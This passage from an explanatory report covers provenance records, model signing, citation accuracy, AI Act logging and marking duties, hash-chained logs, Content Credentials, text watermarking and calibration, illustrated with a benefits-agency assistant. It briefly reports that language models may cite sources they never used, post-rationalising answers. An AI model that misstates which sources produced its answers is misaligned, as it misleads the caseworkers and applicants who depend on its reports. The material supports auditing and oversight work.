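Someone who starts from the letter can follow these links back to a line of the payslip. Staff can also follow them forwards, which is more useful after a mistake. Suppose the agency discovers that the assistant applied last year's income limit for three weeks. Instead of reopening 3,000 applications, staff can list the refusals that used the old limit and pick out the applicants whose income lies between the two limits.

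PROV describes how a figure was produced, but not whether its source supports it. If line 14 gives the total for two months, every row of the table is still correct, because the assistant did derive its figure from that line. *From Agent Traces to Trust* proposes nine relations for the records of AI agents and notes that two of them, "support" and "contradict", have no counterpart in PROV.

The survey also sorts links by how they get into the record. The software can log a link as it happens, for example when it opens the scan. A person or another model can infer one later, by judging whether the payslip supports the income figure. The assistant can also declare one itself, by printing a citation or an explanation of its reasoning. Declared links are the weakest evidence, since a model may cite a passage it never used. An agency that stores all three in the same format, unlabeled, will eventually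 present an assistant's claim about its own work as something the software observed.

### Datasets and their licences

The assistant's configuration, which the table treats as one entity, has its own history, beginning with the data used to train the model. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that the makers of a dataset answer a standard list of questions: why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, which uses suit it, and who maintains it. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, 2019) proposes similar documentation for trained models, including how well they perform for different groups of people.

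A datasheet for 40,000 past benefit decisions might show that 38,000 of them concern salaried workers and that all predate the current rules. A buyer would want to know both facts before signing a contract. But a datasheet is prose that software can't easily search, and its writer often has an interest in the sale.

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components with their suppliers, versions and licences. Software companies first used these lists for code, but the two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover models and datasets too. The value of these lists became clear in 2023, when researchers at Stanford found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a huge public image dataset. A company with complete bills of materials could find out with one search which of its models were affected.

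Both documents are only as accurate as the information people put into them, and licence information has often been missing or wrong. Shayne Longpre, Robert Mahari and colleagues published the first large audit of dataset licences, *The Data Provenance Initiative*, in 2023. They traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their creators and compared the original licences with those shown on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and more than 50% of licence entries were wrong. Developers who relied on the hosting page therefore often didn't know what the creator had allowed.

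Later audits by the same initiative also examined restrictions set by the sources of the data. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) examined 14,000 web domains whose text appears in common training datasets. Within a year, website owners closed off about 5% of all the text in C4, a widely used web collection, and about 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (2024) covered nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the content in the widely used datasets came from sources that restrict commercial use. A bill of materials that gives only the dataset's own licence would therefore omit most of the restrictions. All three audits covered public datasets. For a commercial model, outsiders depend on what the developer discloses.

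### What a signature on a model proves

Model signing relies on a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest. The same file always gives the same digest, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with that digest. To sign a model, the vendor's software computes each file's digest, lists the digests in a manifest, and signs the manifest with a secret key. The agency recomputes the digests and checks the signature with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released version 1.0 of a free tool for signing models in April 2025.

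A valid signature proves that nobody has changed the files since they were signed with a named party's key. This rules out tampering during download or in storage, provided nobody stole the key. It doesn't prove that the vendor could lawfully use the training data, or that the data were any good. The signature will verify even if the model learned from five years of unlawful refusals.

A signature also does not prove that the signed model is the one that answered. If the vendor runs the model on its own servers, the agency sees only the replies. *From Traceability to Justifiability* cites a recent study of nine companies that offer their own models online and seven that host models for others. None of them published information that would let an outsider verify that the model in service was the documented one.

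Names and version numbers don't solve this, because people can change what a name refers to. According to a measurement cited in the same paper, about 41% of changes to model weights on the largest public model registry appeared in neither the model's name nor its documentation. Even if the model stays the same, the assistant's recommendations may change overnight when the vendor rewrites the instructions that precede every application or changes which documents the assistant searches.

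A digest computed over the whole configuration (model version, instructions, tools, search settings) would reveal any such change. *From Traceability to Justifiability* looked for one in the documentation of 47 platforms, 20 for building and releasing software and 27 for running models and AI agents. It graded each platform on four kinds of record, then repeated the grading without access to the first results. No platform recorded a digest of the full configuration by default. Sixteen of the 27 model and agent platforms recorded most of the configuration under a version number, but some of those versions only point to files or settings that can change while the version number stays the same.

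The paper has a single author, who used a language model for the grading, and it describes vendors' documentation rather than their systems' actual behavior. Still, the two rounds agreed on 43 of the 47 grades for this kind of record. The four disagreements don't affect the result, because the blind round also found no platform with such a digest by default. The author expects the finding to become outdated and plans to repeat the survey by February 2027.

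### A record that can block a release

"Justifiability" in the paper's title means that the evidence available at the time justified putting a new version into service. Suppose the vendor tests the assistant on Monday and edits its instructions on Tuesday, and the head of the agency approves the release on Wednesday based on Monday's results. Every step is traceable, but the approval relies on a test of the version before Tuesday's edits.

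The paper sets four conditions that software could check before a release. First, the program that goes into service must be the one that was tested. Second, its full configuration must also be the one that was tested. Third, the test results must come from that configuration, not an earlier one. Fourth, the approval must cover that configuration, come from someone entitled to give it, and be correctly timed relative to the evidence. If any condition fails, the release stops. The case that prompted the paper shows why software should check these conditions. One company's pipeline approved a release based on 14 evidence records, all of which left the field identifying the tested system empty. None of the pipeline's own checks detected this.

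A second part of the study examined 30 public software projects, 15 of them chosen because they had adopted attestation, the practice of publishing signed statements about how they built their files. Seven of the 15 released only source code on the page where they promised attestations, so that page had no built files to check. Those files may well have had valid attestations in other public registries, where the study didn't look. Seven other projects had releases that an outsider could check, and five of those kept the promise in full. These are small numbers from ordinary software, but they give the benefits agency a reason to ask its vendor exactly where it can check such statements.

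### How often citations support the answer

For a single answer, provenance usually takes the form of citations. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, 2023) proposed two measures that others have since adopted with small variations. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. *Citation recall* is the share of statements needing support whose citations fully support them.

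Suppose the assistant drafts a summary of an applicant's situation with 10 statements and gives one citation each for 9 of them. If 7 of the 9 citations support their statements, precision is 78%. Recall is 70%, because 7 of the 10 statements are supported. The two citations that don't support their statements lower both figures, while the statement with no citation lowers only recall. An agency needs both measures because a vendor can easily improve one alone. If the assistant cited sources for only the 3 statements that were easiest to match, and all 3 citations were right, precision would rise to 100% but recall would fall to 30%.

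The agency's requirement concerns the share of recommendations that are traceable, which neither figure measures. If a recommendation rests on five figures and rules, and each independently has a 98% chance of having a supporting citation, there is only a 90% chance that all five do (0.98^5). For 98% of such recommendations to be traceable, each figure or rule would need about a 99.6% chance of having a supporting citation.

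Published results for general-purpose systems are far below that. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Kevin Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on 800 medical questions and checked 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. For GPT-4o with web search, the sources did not support about 30% of statements, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement. *DeepTRACE* (2025) tested AI search engines and "deep research" tools, which write long reports from many web pages, and found citation accuracy between 40% and 80%. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers to news questions and found serious sourcing problems in 31%.

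All of these systems now have successors, so the figures are out of date for anyone choosing a model today. The benefits assistant also has an easier task, because it reads a few documents from one file and doesn't search the web. Still, a small set of good documents doesn't guarantee correct answers. Fuchs, Gelisio and colleagues (2026), in *From Overload to Insights*, built an assistant for scientists at European XFEL, an X-ray laser facility near Hamburg, and restricted it to curated documentation. It wrote code with incorrect calls to the facility's software library. The staff suspected that their request went beyond what the documents covered. The project's 21 requirements include "Provide and verify citations", but many products leave the verification to the user.

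### Whether the cited source produced the answer

A citation can support a statement that the model produced without using the cited source. For example, a model may state from its training that the income limit is 1,800 euros, and only then find a document that agrees. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Jonas Wallat and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalisation and estimates that it affected up to 57% of citations in its experiments. If the legislature later changes the limit, the model may keep using the old figure, and its record of correct citations would have given no warning.

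More detailed logs won't show whether the assistant's answer depended on the rules, as *From Agent Traces to Trust* explains. A log can show that the assistant opened the rules before it answered, but to find out whether different rules would have changed the answer, someone has to change them and run the assistant again. A tester could replace the 1,800 in the rules with 2,100 and see whether the recommendation for an applicant on 1,940 euros changes from refuse to grant. The assistant's answers may vary between identical runs, so the tester has to repeat the original case as well as the altered one. If the limit also appears in a guidance note in the same file, changing it in only one place may have no effect even though the assistant reads both.

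Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool State to Scientific Action*, ran an experiment on AI agents for biomedical research using faulty graphics processors (the chips that run most AI models) that returned wrong numbers without any error message. They saved the relevance scores that a literature search produced on faulty and on healthy hardware, then gave each set of scores to the same agent, running on healthy hardware. The agent had to search, read up to six papers, and judge, with citations, whether the literature supported a scientific claim.

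The main test used 27 combinations of faults and claims, selected because the fault had changed the top ten search results, and repeated them in eight batches with two small language models. In seven combinations, the agent consistently cited different evidence when it had the faulty scores but reached the same verdict. Restoring the correct scores brought back the original citations. One of these claims concerned a mechanism of nerve-cell death. One model cited a sentence about how cells recycle their own parts when it had the correct scores, and one about how cells sense the size of microbes when it had the faulty scores. Neither sentence supports the claim, but both times the model answered "supported", which is the correct verdict, so scoring only verdicts would have missed both citation errors.

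The seven combinations cover only two claims, and the effect depends on selecting cases where the search results changed. In 382 comparisons that Yi and colleagues had not selected this way, faulty scores changed the citations 5 times, and repeating the run with correct scores changed them 8 times. When they blanked out the papers' titles and abstracts and kept the original prompt, both models answered "not enough information" in all 243 attempts. The models therefore depended on the text they read, even though particular citations didn't show what they had relied on.

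### What the AI Act requires of logs

When an assistant sends letters or changes database entries, the agency also needs a log of these actions. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs automatically. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from Germany's electrotechnical association, these logs should help identify new risks and substantial changes to the system, let the provider monitor it once it is on the market, and let the deployer monitor its operation.

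The Act sets minimum log contents for only one group of systems, those that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For the benefits assistant, the Act states only what the logs are for and lets the provider choose the fields. A provider could log every error message and version change and comply with Article 12 without recording which line of which payslip a recommendation used.

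The Act requires providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. If an applicant's appeal takes a year to reach a hearing, an agency that keeps logs for only the minimum period will have deleted the evidence by then. The agency should base its retention period on the time limits for appeals.

Two standards, neither final as of mid-2026, are meant to fill in the details. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, provides the technical foundation, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, refers to it and connects it to the AI Act (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*).

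The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 covers how to design logging systems, what triggers an entry, what to record, and who gets access to the logs. It groups triggers into three kinds: normal operation (software errors, unusual inputs, user requests), automated monitoring (signs of bias or of a model's performance drifting), and human oversight. According to its introduction, developers can't fully know what is worth logging until the system is running.

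CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft of prEN 18229-1, is organised more closely around the Act. Its contents list has separate headings for events that help analyse hazards, events that may indicate a substantial modification, events for the provider's monitoring and events for the deployer's. Another heading covers continual reassessment of which events to log, which fits the difficulty the ISO draft describes. Other headings cover storage, retention, privacy and the protection of logs.

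### How a hash chain exposes tampering

Protecting logs is important because the organisation that keeps them is often the one their contents could embarrass. If the assistant recommended a refusal based on the wrong rule, a manager could quietly change the entry before the appeal, and an ordinary log file would show no sign of the edit.

A hash chain makes such a change visible. The software computes a digest of the first entry, e₁. For each later entry, it joins the entry to the previous digest and computes a new digest from both:

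h₁ = H(e₁), and then hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Each digest depends on every entry before it. If the manager alters entry 417, its digest no longer matches, and anyone who recomputes the chain will notice. To hide the change, she would have to recompute digest 417 and every digest after it.

For someone with full access to the log, that takes seconds, so the chain is only useful if its latest digest is kept somewhere she can't reach. The agency could send the digest, which is 64 characters long if it uses the common SHA-256 function, to its inspectorate every Friday. If an auditor later recomputes the chain and gets a different digest for a given Friday, she knows that somebody has since changed, removed or inserted an entry from before that date. The changes begin after the last Friday whose digest still matches. Entries made since the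 most recent Friday can still be altered without detection, so an agency worried about this can send the digest daily or hourly.

Even then, the chain proves only that the log hasn't changed since Friday. It can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded every event. Finding missing entries requires a second source. If the post room counted 1,000 applications and the log contains 988 recommendations, someone should look for the other twelve.

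The technique is decades old and requires few resources, but it doesn't seem to have reached the records of AI agents. *From Agent Traces to Trust* distinguishes records that are only logged, records that reveal tampering, and records with an attestation of their integrity. It found protection against tampering to be the least developed attribute in the works it reviewed. The descriptions of the tracing systems it compared mention neither tamper-evidence nor signatures. The survey points out that without them, a record is only as trustworthy as whoever holds it.

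The survey covers 71 works, found by following citations from 15 starting points. Seventeen are preprints that have not yet been peer-reviewed, many of them about monitoring and enforcement. No second reader independently checked the coding of the works, and a system may have protections that its published description leaves out. The survey also reviews a catalogue of 25 benchmark entries, none of which tests the whole chain from evidence through tools and memory to the final action. A vendor who claims "full provenance" for an agent therefore can't yet cite a standard test to support the claim, so the buyer will have to design one.

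### Correcting a decision after the fact

An unaltered log can still contain a wrong number, and Yi and colleagues show how hard it can be to remove one. In a second experiment, a model predicted whether each of 2,009 compounds would block a potassium channel in the heart, a side effect that can make a drug dangerous. An AI agent used the predictions to choose 402 compounds to measure and, in a separate task, to decide which compounds could go forward without a laboratory test. The team ran 102 requests, 96 of them with predictions from faulty hardware.

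The faults changed 39 decisions. When Yi and colleagues replaced the faulty file of predictions with a correct one after the agent had read it, the agent kept all 39 wrong decisions. When they restored everything, including the agent's conversation history and working variables, to the moment before it read the file and then supplied correct predictions, it got all 39 right, and its decisions on the other 63 requests didn't change. This used about 29,000 tokens (the word fragments by which companies bill for AI) per faulty request, on top of the 44,000 already used.

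The benefits assistant could fail in the same way. A caseworker notices that the payslip covers two months and corrects the income from 1,940 to 970 euros. If the assistant still has the old figure in its working history, it may recommend refusal again, even though the attached document is now correct. To make such errors repairable, the record therefore has to include snapshots of the assistant's state as well as its inputs and outputs.

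Ordinary checks would not have caught these faults. In an earlier series with 16 faulty sets of predictions, checking that the stored data were intact and that all probabilities lay between 0 and 1 caught none of them, while checking the arithmetic itself caught all 16. The usual summary figures didn't reveal the fault either, because it changed which known blockers were on the shortlist of 402 compounds but not their number, 351. Three of the four authors work at INTOSYN AI Labs, which offers a tool for detecting such hardware errors, so independent replication would be welcome. But their general point, that a complete record preserves wrong values as faithfully as right ones, doesn't depend on how common faulty chips are.

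### Privacy, storage and logs that nobody reads

Every record described in this section contains personal data. The provenance record for application 417 includes a payslip, an income and a refusal, and a snapshot of the assistant's state may contain the whole file. A detailed log is therefore a second copy of the agency's most sensitive records, often with weaker access rules than the first. It also shows how many minutes each caseworker spent on each case. This is useful evidence of whether they actually reviewed the case, but managers will also be tempted to use it to monitor staff.

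Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so systems usually keep personal data outside it and store only a digest inside. A plain digest of "income: 1,940 euros" is not safe, because anyone can compute the digests of all incomes from 0 to 10,000 euros and see which one matches. If the software adds a long random number to each record before it computes the digest, guessing no longer works. When the retention period ends, the agency deletes the record and the random number, and the chain still verifies.

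Storage is a smaller problem for this agency than people tend to assume. If each application came to 5 megabytes of scans and logs, a year's 52,000 applications would take up 260 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap disk. Storage is a bigger problem for agents that work for hours and call hundreds of tools, especially if the operator keeps snapshots. The ISO draft warns that logging can slow a system down and make it larger. *From Agent Traces to Trust* recommends logging each step and spending the rest of the budget on the ability to replay a run and on people who judge whether sources support claims, rather than on ever finer logs, which provide neither.

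Staff attention is the main limit on using the log. If reading one complete record takes 10 minutes, reading all 1,000 each week would take 167 hours, the full working time of more than four people. The ISO draft notes that logs are only useful if an organisation can interpret them and has procedures for acting on what they show. The agency therefore has to decide in advance which searches to run automatically, and name someone to deal with the results. A weekly search could list every recommendation that used an outdated edition of the rules, and every refusal that a caseworker approved within 30 seconds.

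Amirhossein Zohrehvand and Aldona Kapacinskaite propose a more thorough remedy in *TRACE*, which is unrelated to the flood-rescue schema of the same name. It is a method for research teams that use AI, based on practices reported in 617 papers on software engineering and security. Their software divides AI-assisted work into bounded units and records what a person asked for, what the AI chose, what somebody checked, and who accepted the result. Work stays visibly marked as unaccepted until someone accepts it, so people can take it up at the pace they can read it. They used the method to write their own proposal and plan a pilot study to test whether it improves research. At the benefits agency, the same rule would keep an unreviewed refusal from going out by default. It would also make the queue grow whenever the assistant worked faster than the caseworkers, and applicants would wait longer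 for their money.

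## Marking content as made by AI

An agency's logs stay where an auditor can ask for them, but pictures, recordings and text move between people and organisations. A caseworker receives an applicant's payslip as an image file, and ordinary image generators can now produce a convincing payslip for a job that doesn't exist. She can't see the generator's logs, so she can only learn where the image came from if that information accompanies it or she can look it up from the image itself.

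### Three methods and what each survives

*Signed metadata* is a digitally signed record, attached to a file, of who made the file and how. A *watermark* is a pattern that the generator spreads through the pixels, the sound or the choice of words. It is too faint for people to notice, but a detector can find it. A *fingerprint* is a short code computed from how the content looks or sounds. The generator's operator stores the code in a database and later compares it with the codes of files that people submit.

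| Method | Usually survives | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Copying or sending the original file | A website re-saves the file, or someone takes a screenshot |
| Watermark | Compression, resizing and screenshots, for images | Edits are heavy, or a text is short or rewritten |
| Fingerprint | Loss of all metadata, and small edits | Nobody registered the original, or edits are heavy |

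Similar pictures have similar fingerprints, whereas changing one pixel completely changes the kind of digest that protects logs. This tolerance causes false matches. One common design reduces each picture to 64 bits and treats two pictures as a match if at most 10 bits differ. If the bits of unrelated pictures agreed only as often as coin tosses, about 1 pair in 100 million would match by accident, so a search through a database of 100 million pictures would return one false match on average. With a limit of 4 bits, accidental matches almost disappear, but the search also misses more cropped or recoloured copies.

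Developers can combine the methods. A watermark can contain a number that identifies a copy of the signed metadata in a database, so a viewer can recover the metadata after a website removes it.

### How a Content Credential works

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. Its metadata is known publicly as Content Credentials.

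1. The software writes *assertions*, which are statements about the file. One might be that a generative model created the image, another that someone later adjusted the colours.
2. It computes a digest of the image data, leaving out the space that the credential itself occupies, and adds this as a further assertion. The digest ties the credential to this image and no other.
3. It lists the digests of all the assertions in a single document, the *claim*, much as a manifest lists the digests of a model's files.
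4. It signs the claim with the signer's secret key.
5. It attaches a *certificate*, in which an outside authority confirms that the matching public key belongs to a named company or device. C2PA keeps a list of authorities that it accepts.
6. When someone opens the image in a viewer that supports the standard, the viewer recomputes the digests and checks the signature. It also checks that the certificate comes from a listed authority and that nobody has revoked it.

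If someone edits the image in a program that supports C2PA, the program adds a new credential and keeps the old one as the history of the original image, which it lists as an "ingredient". A program that doesn't support C2PA either drops the credential or leaves one whose digest no longer matches the image.

### What a valid credential shows

Like the signature on a model, a valid credential shows whose key signed the statements and the image, and that neither has changed since. It does not show that the statements are true or that the scene is real. A camera can correctly sign a photograph of a staged accident, or of a screen showing an AI-made picture.

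In late August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera sign photographs under C2PA. Within weeks, a photographer, Adam Horshack, showed that the camera's multiple-exposure function could put a valid credential on an image the camera had not captured, including an AI-generated one. Nikon suspended the service in September and revoked the certificates it had issued.

Until the revocation, every step of the viewer's check would have succeeded. The key and the certificate were genuine, and nobody had altered the file after signing. The camera had signed a file it should have rejected, and no check of the signature could reveal that. Revocation worked as a remedy, but it also affected honest photographers who had used the same service in those weeks, because nothing in the signatures distinguished their pictures from forgeries.

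### Why a missing credential proves nothing

Most cameras and phones in use have never attached a credential, so most genuine photographs lack one. Many AI models that people run on their own computers don't attach one either. Even when a generator does, the credential is often lost before the content reaches the viewer.

In an October 2025 test, *Washington Post* reporters uploaded a fake video to eight large platforms. They had made it with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which attached a Content Credential. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in a description that they had to open. None of the platforms let users inspect the credential, although some of their owners help run C2PA.

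A test with one video can show that a system fails but not how often. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, ran a larger audit the same autumn. It published 516 AI-made posts on major platforms, which correctly labelled only about 30% of them. Both tests took place before the European and Californian rules on marking applied, so platforms may do better today.

Patchy labelling can also mislead people about unlabelled content. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on some false news headlines but not on others. Participants rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than when no headlines had warnings. People who get used to AI labels may likewise take an unlabelled video for a real one. At the benefits agency, a rule that treats payslips without credentials as suspect would flag nearly every honest applicant who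 photographs a payslip on an old phone.

### How a detector finds a watermark in text

Plain text has no place to attach metadata, and copying a paragraph copies only its characters, so a watermark has to be in the choice of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) describes one method. Before the model picks each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half, then makes the green tokens somewhat more likely. Readers don't notice because the division changes at every step.

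A detector with the key repeats the divisions and counts the green tokens. A person who knows nothing of the key will hit green about half the time. If a text has T tokens, G of them green, the detector computes how far the count lies above what chance would give, in standard deviations:

z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2)

If the watermark raises the green share of a 400-token text (roughly 300 words) to 65%, the detector counts 260 green tokens, compared with the 200 expected by chance. The standard deviation is 10, so z is 6, and about one in a billion unmarked texts of that length would reach that count.

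With only 100 tokens and the same green share, the count is 65 against an expected 50. The standard deviation is 5, so z falls to 3, and an unmarked text would score that high by chance about 1 time in 600. A university that used this cutoff to check 60,000 honest essays of this length would accuse about 100 students.

Rewriting has a similar effect, because the words a person substitutes are green only by chance. If half of the 400 tokens no longer carry the watermark, the green share falls to 57.5%, or 230 tokens, and z is 3 again. Since z grows with the square root of the length, a text with half the surplus in its green share has to be four times as long to reach the same z.

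Formulaic text is also hard to mark. When a model quotes a statute, there is only one correct next word, so the software can't favour green words without misquoting the law. Refusal letters from a benefits agency consist largely of such set phrases, so even a long letter may contain little evidence that a model wrote it.

Quality seems to be less of an obstacle. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024), Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues at Google tested a related method on nearly 20 million responses from the company's Gemini chatbot. Users rated marked and unmarked responses about equally.

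Google's detector finds only Google's watermark. A negative result can mean that a person wrote the text, that another company's model did, or that too little of the watermark is left. A positive result is stronger evidence, but it doesn't prove which model wrote the text. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Nikola Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) showed that outsiders could forge several published watermarks for less than 50 dollars, so a text can appear to come from a model that never produced it.

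### How many flags are wrong

The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how much of the content is AI-made. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 images are AI-made, and a detector flags 90% of these and 1% of the rest. It flags 900 AI-made images and 90 real ones, so 1 in 11 flags is wrong, even though the vendor can truthfully advertise a false alarm rate of 1%.

If only 100 of the 10,000 images are AI-made, the same detector flags 90 of those and 99 real images, so more than half of its flags are wrong.

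The benefits agency is probably closer to the second case. If 10 of the week's 1,000 applicants submit an AI-made payslip, the detector flags 9 of them and about 10 honest people. A flag is therefore a poor reason to refuse an application, but it does justify asking the employer for confirmation. If the agency can compare the stated income with tax records, it has better evidence than any detector, because people can also forge payslips without AI.

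The 1% false alarm rate also needs checking. For a well-designed text watermark, a statistician can calculate the rate from the formula. Many commercial detectors guess from the content's style or texture instead of looking for a watermark. Their error rates have to be measured, and a rate measured on clean images may not hold for payslips photographed in poor light. If the false alarm rate for those photos were 5%, the detector would flag about 50 honest applicants a week along with the 9 forgers.

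### The duties in Article 50

Article 50 of the AI Act contains four duties. Two fall on providers and two on deployers.

| Duty | Who must comply | From when |
|---|---|---|
| Design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated or manipulated audio, images, video and text in machine-readable form, and make the content detectable | Provider | 2 August 2026 for new systems; 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before 2 August |
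| Tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them into categories by bodily features | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Disclose deep fakes, and AI-made text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

Secondary sources disagree about when the marking duty starts because it has two start dates. Providers had to mark the output of new generative systems from 2 August 2026, but in the Digital Omnibus the European Parliament and Council gave them until 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before 2 August. The law firm Reed Smith, for example, gives the December date without mentioning that it applies only to older systems. The extension covered only marking, so a chatbot from before August still had to tell people from 2 August that they were talking to a machine. The Omnibus adds to the confusion by also setting 2 December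 2026 as the start of a separate ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The duties for high-risk systems start after that date.

Organisations that build a system for their own use can't be sure that the Omnibus extension applies to them. The extension covers systems "placed on the market". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), issued on 20 July, describe it as also covering systems "put into service", which would include an assistant that an agency built in-house. The guidelines aren't binding, so such an agency would be safer to treat 2 August as its deadline.

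The guidelines also explain what providers have to mark. Correcting grammar and translating a text don't trigger the duty, but summarising one does. Source code, single words and short strings of numbers are exempt. The benefits assistant's vendor has to mark the refusal letter if the assistant drafts it, but not the figure 1,940 if the assistant takes it from a payslip. The provider must also make a way to detect the mark available to people who may encounter the content, with a result they can read.

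The applicant may still learn nothing from this. The agency's duty to disclose AI-made text applies to text published on matters of public interest, and a letter to one person isn't published. If the letter arrives on paper, any metadata is gone, and she would have to scan or type out the text to test it for a watermark. She would benefit more from a sentence in the letter saying that AI helped with the decision. The agency will have to tell her this once the Act's high-risk duties apply.

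A newspaper that reviews an AI-written article and takes editorial responsibility for it doesn't have to label it. Makers of evidently artistic or satirical deep fakes may disclose them in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Breaches of Article 50 carry the same maximum fines as breaches of the high-risk requirements, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

### What the code of practice adds

Article 50 requires marking that is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, but it names no technique. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, June 2026) acknowledges that in most cases no single technique meets all four requirements. Signatories must therefore use at least two layers, signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, for images, audio, video and text in files that can hold metadata.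 IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news media, points out that only C2PA meets the code's criteria for signed metadata, although the code doesn't name it. The law firm PLMJ describes fingerprinting and logging as complementary measures under the code.

For free-form text, which can't hold metadata, a watermark alone is enough. The code requires one in texts longer than 200 tokens, but states that it may be less reliable at that length than in very long texts. To compensate, providers may restrict the detector to verified experts. This reduces careless accusations, but a student accused of using AI may be unable to run the test herself.

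About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the civil-society project CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. Bontcheva and colleagues state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the preamble to the Omnibus confirms that such codes give no presumption of conformity, unlike a cited harmonised standard. The European Commission nevertheless advertises the code as a way to "guarantee and demonstrate compliance". The practical benefit of signing is lighter supervision. The authorities will concentrate on whether signatories follow the code, while other providers have to explain their own methods and should expect more requests for information.

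Signed metadata also creates a privacy risk. A credential that includes a journalist's name, location or device could endanger her in a dictatorship. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, objected that the code's second draft did not address privacy in its rules on signed metadata. It argued that data protection law isn't sufficient, because people disagree about what counts as personal data in such metadata. The final code partly addresses this objection. It encourages signatories to add richer metadata only if it contains no privacy-sensitive information, and to keep any personal details that are necessary, or that a user asks for, in a separate field. For the rest, it still relies on data protection law.

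### California's AI Transparency Act

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024, with a start date of 1 January 2026. A 2025 amendment, Assembly Bill 853, moved the start to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50.

The California act applies to providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users. They must mark AI-made images, video and audio with a hidden disclosure that records the provider, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique number. They must also let users add a visible label and offer the public a free detection tool. The penalty is 5,000 dollars per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a new one.

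The European duty applies more broadly, since it includes text and has no minimum number of users, but it requires less information. The guidelines require a mark showing that the content is AI-made, not a full history of where it came from or who changed it.

The larger difference concerns the platforms that failed the *Washington Post*'s test. A platform that just passes on other people's content is not a deployer under the AI Act, and the European Commission only encourages it to preserve the marks. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks such as disinformation, and marks can help them do so, but Article 50 of the AI Act doesn't itself forbid platforms from removing credentials.

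From 1 January 2027, California will require platforms with more than two million monthly users to check content for provenance data in a widely adopted standard, tell users when they find it, and not knowingly strip it where keeping it is technically feasible. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let buyers record such data in their pictures. If both rules work, many more genuine photographs will carry credentials, and a missing credential will gradually become more informative. Many more devices will also hold signing keys, and each manufacturer will have to avoid Nikon's mistake.

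## Measuring whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A caseworker who can trace every figure in a recommendation still has to choose which of the week's 1,000 recommendations to trace. The benefits assistant could help by stating how likely each one is to be right. Suppose it states 97% for 700 cases, 90% for 200 and 80% for the other 100. The caseworker can use these percentages only if somebody has compared them with how often the assistant was right.

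### Uncertainty that more information would remove

Gray's distinction between missing knowledge and natural variation affects what a caseworker should do about a doubtful case. Two applications may both be given 80% confidence. In one, the March payslip is unreadable, and a new copy would settle the question. In the other, a seasonal worker's claim depends on what she will earn over the next six months, which no document can show yet, so asking her for more paperwork would only delay her money.

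Most of the assistant's uncertainty can probably be removed, because the rules and a complete file usually determine the right decision. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that once a model has given an answer, it is either right or wrong. A predictor that lacks information or computing power can still be uncertain whether the answer is right.

One way to find out whether missing information matters is to supply it and ask again. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that a model's estimate of whether it could answer a question rose when they gave it relevant source text. If the assistant's confidence rises from 80% to 97% after it reads a clean copy of the payslip, the bad scan was causing the lower confidence. If it stays at 80%, either the outcome is unpredictable or the assistant can't make use of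 the document.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right in 90% of the cases where it states 90% confidence. A full review of the week's recommendations would show how well calibrated the benefits assistant is.

| Stated confidence | Cases | Errors that this figure implies | Actual errors | Actual accuracy |
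|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 700 | 21 | 28 | 96% |
| 90% | 200 | 20 | 24 | 88% |
| 80% | 100 | 20 | 28 | 72% |

The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). A statistician sorts the cases into bands of similar confidence, takes the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and weights it by the band's share of all cases:

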